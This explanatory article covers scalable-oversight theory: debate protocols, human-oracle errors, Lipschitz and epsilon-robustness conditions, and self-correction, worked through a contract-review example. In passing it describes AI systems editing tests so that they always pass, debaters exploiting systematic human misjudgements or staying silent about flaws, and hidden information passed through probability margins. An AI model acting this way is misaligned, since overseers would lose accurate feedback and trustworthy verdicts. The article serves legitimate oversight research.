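# Oversight protocols that stay correct when a small fraction of human answers are wrong

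## Checking AI work by asking people who are sometimes wrong

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to an AI system whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Developers train such systems partly by rewarding good outputs, so they need a way to tell which outputs are good. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and automated tests can check many programs. There is no such test for a legal contract or a piece of social-science research, so people have to judge it, and their time is limited. A scalable oversight protocol is a set of rules under which AI systems do most of the checking and people answer only a few questions. Most of the mathematical guarantees for these protocols assume that people answer those questions correctly. People often get them wrong, and since 2023 theorists have been studying what a protocol can still guarantee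 when a bounded share of the answers is wrong.

Some software companies already have more AI output than their staff can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The volume of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Reviewers commented about as often as before and approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Late in the period, the firm began to send many changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

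Code can at least be tested, but tests can mislead too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites slightly misconfigured training environments in which AI systems learned to edit the tests so that they always passed. In some cases, the same systems later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

### A contract that nobody will read in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a contract drafted by a language model. Deciding whether a passage is correct requires human judgement, and every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But paying experts to read the whole document to produce one training label is infeasible. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI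 system reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports, for each law, whether the company has broken it.

Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages, in 40 clauses of 25 passages each. The questions about it form a tree. The top question is "Is this contract fit to sign?" It branches into 40 questions, one per clause, and each of those branches into 25 more, one per passage. A person is consulted only at the leaves of the tree, where a lawyer reads the passage and answers yes or no. A rule that all parties accept in advance then combines the answers. A clause passes if all its passages pass, and the contract passes if all its clauses pass.

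This procedure is the reference computation, M. We would trust its result, but we cannot run it in practice, because at ten minutes a passage it would take about 167 hours of a lawyer's time, or four working weeks, for a single draft. The verifier, the party that has to reach a verdict, can ask perhaps three questions. Choosing them at random would be nearly useless, since even a random sample of ten passages finds a single bad one only once in a hundred tries.

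Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is one way to choose the questions better. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, each attacking the weakest part of the other's case, until the dispute narrows to a point small enough for a person to judge. Developers reward the winner, hoping that honesty is the winning strategy.

In the simplest version for the contract, one AI system, Alice, defends the draft and writes down an answer for each of the 1,000 passages. A second, Bob, searches those answers, because a lawyer has no time to, and attacks the draft by naming one of them as false. The lawyer then reads only the passage for that answer. The draft passes if the lawyer agrees with Alice and fails otherwise.

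*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger M, which lays out every possible argument and counterargument and calls a judge at the end of every branch. The paper compares a debate to a game of Go. A single game follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but if the players are strong, it is still evidence about who holds the better position.

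Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that for a wide class of computations, the verifier needs only a fixed number of human answers, however long the computation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that a verifier can decide a debate about any function computable by a circuit of *s* logic gates by inspecting log *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. But one wrong answer can do more damage when the verdict depends on fewer answers.

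### Provers, verifiers and black boxes

The vocabulary for stating such guarantees comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A prover is a powerful party, which the verifier has no reason to trust, that tries to convince the verifier of a claim. Here the prover is an AI system, and a debate has two of them. A protocol has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can get a true claim accepted.
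- **Soundness:** no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

The two conditions take a slightly different form in debate because the verifier has help. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined them using two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning at or below *s*, whatever she does. The honest side must do this with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

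Soundness therefore depends on Bob doing the job. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, regard this as a serious weakness. Debate works only if the two systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them is truthful. The researchers doubt that developers can count on any of these conditions, so they study protocols with a single prover, where soundness cannot depend on a second system.

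The theory models people as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer without showing how it got there. Both the verifier and the provers can consult the oracle. The provers' access represents how much a language model has learned about what people would say. Only the verifier's questions go to actual people, so only those take human time.

Treating human judgement as a black box rules out using some of the most powerful theorems in the field. The most famous of them, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier with modest computing power can check any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even one that runs for an exponentially long time, by questioning one untrusted prover. The proof turns logic into algebra. "P and Q" becomes the product of two numbers, and the verifier tests the prover at points where the variables take values like 5 or 17 instead of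 0 (false) and 1 (true). A product is defined for any numbers, but if the computation includes a lawyer's judgement, the verifier needs the lawyer's answer to a question whose letters have been replaced by arbitrary numbers, and no such answer exists. If we had the source code for human judgement, we could turn that into algebra too, but we don't have it.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it holds whatever oracle the parties consult. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because it is false with some oracles. Chen and colleagues quote a rule from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Guan and colleagues also support the rule, because nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, and a guarantee that holds for any oracle does not depend on guessing their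 abilities.

In a debate, the verifier only needs to ask people ordinary questions, because the opponent catches the prover's lies. The proof of IP = PSPACE has a single prover and uses algebra to catch them instead. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover system covers all computations if it must be relativising, meaning that it works with any oracle (here, the people answering questions). Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if the output depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Their own protocols mostly avoid this problem by covering only computations whose output stays the same when a small share of the answers are changed.

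A protocol that works for any oracle treats the human as a black box, so it doesn't use anything psychologists have learned about where people go wrong. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory of debate shares this limitation.

### Two meanings of a correct verdict

So far "the right verdict" has meant the verdict that M would give. But M asks people questions, so its verdict can depend on answers that may be wrong. Let H, the human oracle, represent the people the verifier can consult, with the answers they actually give. Let H\*, the ideal oracle, represent the answers they ought to give. An oracle error is a question on which H and H\* differ. M(H) is the verdict from running M in full with the real people, and M(H\*) is the verdict from running it with the right answers.

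Suppose passage 612 of the contract limits the supplier's liability, and a misplaced comma extends the limit to losses from the supplier's own fraud. Lawyers tend to miss the comma and approve the passage. The other 999 passages are fine, and the lawyers judge them correctly. Then M(H) is "fit to sign" and M(H\*) is "not fit to sign". Bob correctly names passage 612, but the lawyer approves it and Alice wins. The verdict matches M(H), so the soundness theorem holds even though the client signs a bad contract.

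Most theorems about oversight protocols give the first kind of correctness, agreement with M(H). *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay on the 2023 results, states the aim that good supervision should create the same incentives as unlimited human judgement. A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for H\*, but using it that way would require the verifier to question H\*, and there is no such person to ask. Getting from M(H) to M(H\*) therefore requires a further assumption about how H and H\* are related.

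Buhl and colleagues treat the two steps as separate claims in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe in a particular setting. Two of the claims in the case are that the trained system's outputs match those of M, up to small perturbations, and that M's outputs are mostly true. The argument relies on M because nobody can compare the system's outputs with the truth directly. A proof can settle the first claim, but the second needs evidence about people, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument.

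Even M(H\*) can be wrong. Buhl and colleagues worry about arguments that use one term in two senses. Suppose "delivery" means dispatch in clause 4 of a contract and arrival in clause 30. Each passage may be sound when a lawyer reads it alone, so an M that uses human answers only at the leaves will miss the conflict. Better answers would not fix this, because the fault is in the design of M.

### Noise and systematic error

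The harm an oracle error does depends a good deal on whether it recurs when someone asks the question again. If fifteen lawyers each misjudge a passage one time in five, independently of one another, a majority will misjudge it only about four times in a thousand. Repetition removes such random errors, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to average out over training anyway.

In passage 612, by contrast, all fifteen lawyers missed the same comma. This error is systematic, so asking again only produces the same wrong answer and more confidence in it. Much human error may be like this. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated, both over time and across judges.

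An AI system can also learn to predict people's systematic errors. In its list of research directions, the AI developer Anthropic draws a similar distinction between a reward signal R, which reflects what fallible people judge to be correct, and an inaccessible signal R\*, which reflects what is correct. A model that can predict the difference between the two may learn to exploit it, like a student who works out which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as right. If Alice had that skill, she could word a bad passage in a way the lawyers reliably misjudge, without needing to hide it from them.

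The 2023 paper partly accounts for human error. Its main theorem lets the oracle answer "yes" to each question with some probability. Alice states this probability for each step, and Bob may challenge one of them. The verifier puts the challenged question to people many times and compares how often they say "yes" with Alice's probability. However, the target is still the answer that people tend to give. If nine lawyers in ten approve passage 612, an honest Alice states 0.9.

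The theorem also requires M to be insensitive to small shifts in these probabilities. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that M accepts must change by less than *K* times δ, for some constant *K*. The number of human answers then grows with *K*². This condition works well when the oracle is slightly off on every question, but doesn't help when it is completely wrong on a few. If one answer changes from a certain "no" to a certain "yes", δ is 1, so for any *K* of 1 or more the condition allows M's output to flip too.

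### The question left open in 2023

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2023. They wrote that human judgement is fallible in many ways, and that in practice the oracle is often a reward model, an AI system that learns to imitate human ratings from a limited sample, which adds errors of its own. They called their theorem a partial answer and left two versions of the remaining question open. The first is whether debate can verify a computation when the oracle errs on an arbitrary but small subset of questions. The second is whether it can do so when the oracle makes arbitrary errors on a random subset.

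The two versions differ in how the errors are chosen. Suppose the lawyers are wrong about ten of the 1,000 passages. In the second version, the ten are chosen at random, so passage 612 has a one in a hundred chance of being among them. In the first version, the ten may fall anywhere, so we have to plan for the case in which passage 612 is one of them. In that case, a verifier whose only trusted source is H cannot tell the bad contract from a good one, because the lawyers give the same answers about both. A positive answer to the first version therefore has to restrict M as well as the number of errors, and can cover only computations that do not depend on a single passage.

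The second version is not obviously safe either, though it sounds much easier. Even if the wordings people misjudge are random, Alice chooses which wording goes into the contract. If people misjudge one wording in a hundred, and Alice can predict which, she needs a hundred drafts of a passage on average to find one they will wrongly accept.

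## Why a debate can turn on one wrong answer

The contract debate, in which Alice writes down 1,000 answers and Bob disputes one of them, is a special case of a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call doubly-efficient debate. They call it that because both the verifier and the honest debaters can do their parts with a realistic amount of work. The original theory of debate, from 2018, put no limit on the work an honest debater might have to do. In doubly-efficient debate, M can be any procedure that mixes ordinary computing steps with questions to people.

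### One disputed line

Alice runs M and writes a transcript with one line for each step. The contract takes 1,041 lines, with 1,000 for the passages, 40 for the clauses and one for the contract as a whole. Where M calls for a lawyer's answer, Alice writes the answer she expects the lawyer to give. Bob then names one line that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on, and the verifier reads only those. If the line is a calculation, such as whether clause 7 passes given the answers about its 25 passages, the verifier redoes it. If the line is a human answer, the verifier asks a person the question. Alice wins if the result matches her line, and otherwise Bob wins.

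If M accepts the contract, Alice can copy out M's real transcript, and whichever line Bob picks will hold up. If M rejects it, Alice still needs a transcript that ends in "fit to sign". If every line followed from the earlier ones and every recorded answer matched what people say, her transcript would be M's own and would end in "not fit". So at least one line is false, and Bob can find it by running M himself.

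Suppose M takes *T* steps and asks questions of length *l*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T* and the verifier needs time proportional to *l* log *T*. The verifier asks people at most one question, however large *T* is. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because it can't make a false line true.

These resource requirements depend on cross-examination, in which the verifier can read selected parts of the transcript and the parties can question separate copies of each debater. For a language model, deleting the earlier messages from its context is enough to produce such a copy. Without cross-examination, the debaters can find the error by binary search. Alice describes M's state at the midpoint of the computation, Bob chooses the half he says contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left.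 A million-step computation takes about twenty rounds. The verifier has to read a full snapshot of M's memory in each round, but people still judge only one step.

Alice can also supply the object that M checks, such as the contract itself or a research plan with its justification, with essentially the same amount of work. The theorem then covers any solution that people could verify by going through a complete transcript. Requiring such a transcript is a real restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach its answer through a few steps that people cannot judge, and the version they can judge may be too long to write down.

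### The debaters choose the question

Suppose lawyers misjudge 0.1% of passages. If the verifier asked a lawyer about a random passage, the answer would be wrong one time in a thousand. But in a debate, Bob picks the passage, and he needs only one that lawyers misjudge. If the errors are independent, a contract of 1,000 passages has a 63% chance of containing at least one such passage.

Even when M tolerates some wrong answers, a truthful Alice can lose the debate. Suppose the client will sign any contract with at least 950 sound passages. All 1,000 passages in this one are sound, but passage 87 contains a double negative that lawyers mistake for an error. With these lawyers' answers, M counts 999 sound passages and approves the contract, and it would still do so if they misjudged 49 more. In the debate, Alice truthfully writes "sound" on every line. Bob names passage 87, the lawyer disagrees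 with Alice, and the contract fails.

Alice could have won by writing "unsound" for passage 87, which is false but matches what the lawyer would say. The contract would still have passed with 999. This is consistent with the theorem, which defines an honest debater as one who predicts human answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can simulate human judgements accurately, but not that they will report them honestly. The training therefore rewards Alice for predicting the human answer, even when she knows it is wrong.

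It is hard for Alice to defend a bad contract, because if her transcript contains a false line that people judge correctly, Bob will pick it. But if she drafts the contract herself, she needs only one harmful passage, and she can search through wordings, without using any human time, until she finds one she predicts lawyers will approve.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example that involves no AI. Robert Moses held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in them gave him great power, and the politicians who sponsored and passed the laws did not know how much. The essay's remedy is to have an equally skilled opponent take part in the drafting. This works if the opponent can show the legislators what a phrase does, but the opponent loses the argument if they still misread it after the explanation.

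Training would make this worse. If Bob objects to passage 612, where lawyers reliably miss the comma, he loses the debate each time, so he learns to leave such passages alone. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues continue the debate without human judges, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Bob would say nothing about passage 612, so the client would never hear about the comma.

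Researchers have known about this weakness since debate was first proposed. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei ask what happens if one debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A single debate follows one path through the possible arguments, so Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The judge may also show belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by its logic. In slides on the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as future work the problem of debaters exploiting questions that judges systematically get wrong.

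Irving (2025) explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a low human error rate does not guarantee correct debate outcomes, because trained debaters may steer nearly all of their disputes to the small share of questions that people misjudge. People could then be right 99.9% of the time on the questions they normally meet but wrong most of the time on the questions they judge in debates.

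### When people disagree

So far the human oracle has given each question one fixed answer. Real lawyers disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model the oracle as the judgement of a randomly chosen person, which means the same question can get a different answer the next time. The one-line check then no longer works. Alice could record a "yes" that only one lawyer in ten would give, and a "no" when the verifier asked again would not prove that she had lied. In the stochastic protocol, which handles random answers, Alice therefore has to state a probability for each line, and the protocol uses that probability to draw the line's answer at random.

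The stated probabilities will always be slightly off, and over a long computation small errors can add up. This is why the theorem limits M's sensitivity to small shifts. To state the limit exactly, take any other oracle H′, and let δ be the largest difference, over all questions, between the probability of a "yes" from H and from H′. M is *K*-Lipschitz at H if, on every input,

|P[M(H) accepts] − P[M(H′) accepts]| < *K* · δ.

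Any machine that runs for *T* steps meets the condition for some *K* proportional to *T*, so the important question is whether the machine also meets it for a much smaller *K*.

The debate starts from Alice's claim that M accepts with probability at least 2/3. The parties set *d* = ⌈150*K*⌉, which is 150 times *K*, rounded up, and then go through the transcript one line at a time:

1. Alice states the probability *p* that the next line is a "yes", given the lines it depends on.
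2. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. The line becomes "yes" if the result is at most *p*, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate go on or aborts it, which amounts to a claim that *p* is wrong.
5. If Bob aborts, the verifier collects *r* = 192*d*² log 100 fresh samples of the disputed line (the logarithm is the natural one). Where the line is a human answer, each sample is a new answer from a person. Alice loses if the share of "yes" differs from *p* by 1/(4*d*) or more, and wins otherwise.
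6. If Bob never aborts, the last line of the transcript is the verdict.

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. M requires Alice to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She excludes one and states that a person would see such a flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob aborts, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

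The jointly drawn number stops either debater from choosing convenient answers. The fractional part of the sum of the two contributions is uniformly random if at least one contribution is uniformly random and neither debater can adjust theirs to the other. An honest debater can therefore make the draw fair without the opponent's cooperation.

The margins are set so that honest debaters win disputes. An honest debater estimates each probability to within 1/(8*d*) by simulating many human answers, and the verifier's sample is about as accurate. An honest Alice therefore almost always stays within the verifier's limit of 1/(4*d*). An honest Bob aborts only if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2*d*), in which case the verifier will almost always agree with him.

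If an honest Bob has let every line pass, each probability that Alice stated was almost certainly within 1/*d* of the human one. The debate then proceeds exactly like a run of M with a slightly different oracle H′, which is within 1/*d* of H on every question. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the probability that M accepts by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150 because *d* is at least 150*K*. If M accepts a false claim with probability below 1/3, Alice can win with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5, where the last two terms allow for unlucky samples. An honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. About 130 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 1%.

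In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) writes the protocol in about twenty lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The accompanying proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, is slightly stronger than the paper's because it needs the Lipschitz condition only at the input under debate. The two proofs also use different constants, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean ones if in doubt.

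The number of human answers grows with *K*² but not with *T*, and it is very large. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, the verifier's limit is 1/600, and *r* is about 20 million. At ten minutes an answer, settling one dispute about a passage would take more than three million hours of lawyers' time, while one lawyer can read the whole contract in 167 hours. A sharper analysis might reduce the number of answers by only a factor of ten at the same precision. A less sensitive M would not help much either, because *K* has to be above 1/3 for a change in people's answers to reverse M's verdict at all, and that still means more than two million answers. The theorem shows how the number of answers grows, but its constants are not a practical plan for a real debate.

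The margins also let Alice adjust each probability slightly without losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use these adjustments to pass the verifier information unrelated to the claim while the verdict stays correct. It also shows that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### What the Lipschitz condition covers

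Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by comparing two statistics about a population. The average of everyone's yes-or-no answers hardly changes if each answer becomes slightly less reliable, but a single wrong answer can change whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of error in each answer, the odd-or-even result is right only about 57% of the time. They argue that a computation this sensitive to errors has almost no meaningful result to verify.

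The contract example is nearly as fragile, though, and its result is clearly meaningful. Suppose all 1,000 passages are sound and M asks one lawyer about each. If lawyers always approve sound passages, M always accepts. If they approve them 99.9% of the time, M accepts with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Smaller shifts reduce the chance of acceptance by even more relative to their size, and *K* is about 1,000. The protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, so it saves none here. Yet the paper's own motivating example is a contract in which every passage matters.

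Changing M to ask fifteen lawyers about each passage and take the majority answer solves this problem. Suppose every lawyer's chance of judging any given passage correctly falls from 100% to 95%. M would almost never approve a sound contract with one lawyer per passage, but with fifteen it still approves one 99.98% of the time, and *K* falls from about 1,000 to about 5. The condition was designed for this kind of error, a small shift in the probability of every answer, and M can meet it by asking more people.

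The same fifteen-lawyer M fails on the contract with the comma in passage 612. All fifteen lawyers wrongly approve that passage, as any others would, and judge the other 999 correctly. Only 15 of the 15,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of 0.1%, but M accepts a contract it should reject. The Lipschitz condition still holds with *K* at about 5, but because lawyers always get passage 612 wrong, δ is 1 and the condition sets no limit.

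The verifier's sampling doesn't help either. If Alice states a probability of 1 for passage 612 and Bob aborts, the verifier collects hundreds of millions of answers, finds that every one is "yes", and rules for Alice. The protocol treats both randomness in people's answers and their lack of knowledge as a probability. The 2024 version of the paper suggests that later models might separate the two.

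A small *K* also isn't enough to tell which computations could tolerate a few such errors. For example, suppose one machine picks a passage at random, asks a lawyer whether it is sound, and returns the answer. If lawyers are always wrong about one passage in 1,000, the machine's chance of accepting changes by 0.1 percentage points. Another machine asks only about passage 612, so an error on that passage reverses its verdict. Both machines are *K*-Lipschitz for any *K* above 1, because δ measures the largest shift on any single question and doesn't depend on how many questions people get wrong.

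## Computations whose output survives some wrong answers

The Lipschitz condition covers a small shift in every answer. When a few answers are completely wrong, it is simpler to count them. Chen and colleagues proposed a condition based on this count in July 2026. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same after any change to at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives. Guan and colleagues published a simpler version in October.

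### Counting altered answers

Both definitions describe M as a circuit, a fixed diagram of logic gates in which some gates send a yes-or-no question to the oracle. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. M can still consult a panel by naming the person being asked in each question, so lawyer 7 and lawyer 8 can give different answers about passage 612.

Suppose M asks *q* questions when it runs on a contract *x*. Guan and colleagues cut the oracle out and feed M a list *w* of *q* answers instead. The list determines M's output, and it also determines which questions M asks along the way. An answer in the list counts as altered if the oracle would have answered that question differently. M is ε-robust with respect to *x* if

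M(*x*, *w*) = M(*x*, H) whenever |{ *j* : *w*ⱼ ≠ H(questionⱼ(*w*)) }| ≤ ε · *q*.

The definition requires M's output to be the same as it would be with the oracle's own answers whenever at most ε*q* of those answers are altered. This must hold even if an opponent chooses the alterations. The limit applies to answers rather than distinct questions, so if M sends the oracle the same question 500 times and the oracle is wrong about it, all 500 answers count as wrong.

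Suppose M is ε-robust when the ideal oracle answers its questions. If real lawyers answer instead, and at most a fraction ε of their answers in that run are wrong, then M(H) equals M(H\*) by the definition of ε-robustness. A protocol that finds M(H) therefore also finds M(H\*).

Chen and colleagues needed M to be robust for another reason. A prover who wants a false verdict then has to falsify many answers, so a verifier can catch the lie by checking a random sample of them. Chen and colleagues also argue, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did for the Lipschitz condition, that an output means little if a few mistakes could change it. The contract is a counterexample to both arguments.

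Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness on every input, while Guan and colleagues' requires it only on the input under review. If the client will sign any contract with at least 950 sound passages out of 1,000, M is 0.05-robust on a contract in which all 1,000 are sound, but one wrong answer can change the verdict on a contract with exactly 950.

Borderline contracts like this are hard to avoid. If we turn a contract that M accepts into one that it rejects by replacing one passage at a time, the verdict changes at some step. If M's verdict depends only on the answers to one question about each passage, then changing a single answer just before that step would have reversed the verdict. So an M of this kind is never robust on every input, unless it gives all contracts the same verdict or we can rule out the borderline ones in advance.

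The version by Guan and colleagues allows M to have borderline inputs, but its guarantee doesn't cover them. A verifier without the resources to run M may not know whether the contract they are checking is borderline.

### When one answer changes the later questions

If M fixes all its questions in advance, we can measure the fraction of altered answers by counting the positions where the two lists of answers differ and dividing by the length of the list. This is the fractional Hamming distance between the lists. This measure stops working when M makes adaptive queries, whose wording depends on earlier answers.

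Suppose M's first question is whether English law governs the contract. If the answer is yes, the next 99 questions are whether each of the contract's 99 clauses is valid under English law. If it is no, they are the same questions about New York law. M approves the contract if most of the 99 answers are yes. English law does govern this contract, and all 99 clauses are valid under English law but invalid under New York law.

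Suppose a lawyer gets the first question wrong. M moves on to New York law, the other lawyers correctly answer "no" 99 times, and M rejects the contract, so one wrong answer in 100 has reversed the verdict.

The Hamming distance does not reflect how small an error produced this run. The original run contained 100 yeses and this one contains 100 noes, so the two lists are as far apart as they can be, and a rule that covers only nearby lists does not apply to the second. The nearby list has "no" as its first answer and keeps the other 99 yeses. M would approve the contract on that list, because it would treat those yeses as answers about New York law. By this measure, M appears to survive errors in 49 of its 100 answers.

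Chen and colleagues therefore count the alterations in the order in which M asks its questions:

1. Sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels.
2. Take the oracle's answers to the first level and alter some of them.
3. Work out the second-level questions from the altered answers, put those questions to the oracle, and alter some of the new answers.
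4. Continue through the remaining levels and add up the alterations.

A list is ε-close to the original if this procedure can produce it with at most ε*q* alterations, and M is ε-robust if every ε-close list gives the original output. In the example, one alteration at the first level leads to 99 correct answers about the wrong law, so M is not even 0.01-robust. The formula from Guan and colleagues gives the same count without using levels, because it compares each answer with the oracle's answer to the corresponding question in the altered run.

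To make this M robust, we could have it ask several lawyers which law governs and take the majority answer. But the errors may all fall on that one question. For M to stay correct when 10% of the answers it receives are wrong, more than 20% of them must be about the governing law. Otherwise, the errors could make up half the votes. M can therefore protect at most four pivotal questions this way.

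### Three computations

A rule might approve a contract only if all 100 answers about it are "yes". If every correct answer is "yes", one wrong answer is enough to reject the contract. If 30 of the correct answers are "no", the contract passes only when all 30 are wrongly given as "yes", so the rejection survives any 29 errors. The rule is therefore good at stopping a carelessly drafted contract with many faults, but one wrong answer can let through a contract with a single harmful clause.

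A majority vote tolerates many more errors. If a share *p* of the correct answers are "yes" and *p* is above one half, the output survives any fraction of errors below *p* − 1/2. If 70 of 100 correct answers are "yes", changing 19 of them to "no" leaves 51 and the vote still passes, while changing 20 produces a tie.

Guan and colleagues built majority votes like this for an experiment on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a given digit. It identifies the right digit from 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each circuit uses the oracle's answers on between 256 and about 67 million views of one image and outputs whether most of them support the proposed digit. They computed each circuit's exact robustness by counting how many answers would have to change to flip its output for any of the ten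 digits. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every circuit size.

Those figures come from favourable cases, because Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images for which the smallest circuit accepted the right digit and was at least 0.125-robust. An image on which the classifier did only as well as its average would tolerate errors in at most 9.4% of the answers. They also point out that checking a plain majority doesn't require a prover, because the verifier can estimate it by sampling about as many views as the protocol would check. A prover becomes useful when M processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but it is harder to know whether such computations are robust.

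A tree of majorities is a simple computation that processes its answers in stages. It divides the answers into groups of three, takes the majority of each group, and repeats this on the results until one answer remains. A tree with *d* levels has 3^*d* answers at the bottom. If all of them are correct, an opponent who wants to change the final result has to change two of the three results just below it, then two of the three below each of those, and so on. That takes 2^*d* wrong answers at the bottom, or (2/3)^*d* of the total, a share that shrinks with every level.

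At depth 10, the tree has 59,049 answers, and 1,024 well-placed errors (1.7%) reverse the result. A single majority vote over the same answers would survive 29,524 errors. At depth 20, well-placed errors in 0.03% of the answers reverse the tree's result.

The same tree is extremely reliable when errors are random. If each answer is independently wrong with probability *p*, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8% after one level, 0.23% after two and 0.0016% after three. A ten-level tree would almost never fail, even though about 5,900 of its answers would be wrong, nearly six times as many as an opponent needs to change the output.

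Irving notes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the computation M is typically a recursive tree with human answers at the leaves. Testing such a tree with random errors could suggest that it tolerates a 10% error rate, even though an AI system that chose which answers were wrong could defeat it with far fewer errors. Fractional block sensitivity measures how vulnerable a function is to a few hidden errors.

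### Asking more people

In Irving's description, designing a robust M starts with a fragile procedure, N. N would give a safe result if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but in practice they make too many for N to be safe. One can either invent a new debate protocol for N or turn N into a more robust M and run an existing protocol on M.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, either by asking several people and taking the majority answer or by rephrasing the question. The extra questions need not take much human time, because only the verifier's questions go to actual people.

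A panel of fifteen lawyers who each err independently 20% of the time is wrong about 0.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a panel of three. Even 0.4% is too high when every passage in a contract has to pass, because M would approve a sound contract of 1,000 passages only 1.4% of the time. It takes 41 lawyers per passage to bring the chance of wrongly rejecting that contract below 1%.

Shared errors limit how much a larger panel can help. Suppose lawyers are still wrong 20% of the time on average, but half of their errors come from passages that fool everyone. Those passages make up 10% of the total, and on the rest, each lawyer errs independently one time in nine. A majority of fifteen is now wrong about 10% of the time, and adding more lawyers cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Replacing the lawyers with copies of one AI model could make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is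 Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

Asking 41 lawyers about each passage instead of 15 does not make M more robust in the sense of the definition. The answers about any one passage are a thousandth of the total, and wrong answers from slightly more than half of that passage's lawyers are enough to change its majority. With 15 lawyers per passage, 8 wrong answers out of 15,000 can reverse the verdict, and with 41 it takes 21 out of 41,000, almost the same fraction.

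A better rule for combining the answers would not help much. If all the answers about passage 612 are wrong, no rule can distinguish the bad contract from a good one, because M receives the same answers about both. An error rate of one in a thousand is enough to make all those answers wrong, as long as M asks about each passage equally often and each answer concerns only one passage. To tolerate that error rate, M has to get information about passage 612 from questions about something else.

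### Correcting a program with its own answers

Some mathematical functions can be computed correctly even when some of the answers used are wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, asked how to use a program that is right on most inputs but may be wrong on the one we care about. Checking it against a second program is risky because different programmers often make the same mistakes, as Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. A self-corrector instead runs the same program on different inputs.

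Let P be a program that should compute *f*, and suppose *f* is linear, which means that *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). To find *f*(*x*), choose a random number *r* and compute

P(*x* + *r*) − P(*r*).

If P's answers for *x* + *r* and *r* are both correct, their difference is *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), which equals *f*(*x*). The corrector never relies on P's answer for *x*.

For example, let *f*(*x*) be the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 101, and let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 100, with addition starting again from 0 after 100. The correct value of *f*(40) is 19. Suppose P always returns 20 for this input and is right about all the others. Asking P about 40 repeatedly would give 20 every time. If we choose *r* = 73 instead, then *x* + *r* is 12. P correctly returns 36 for 12 and 17 for 73, and the difference is 19.

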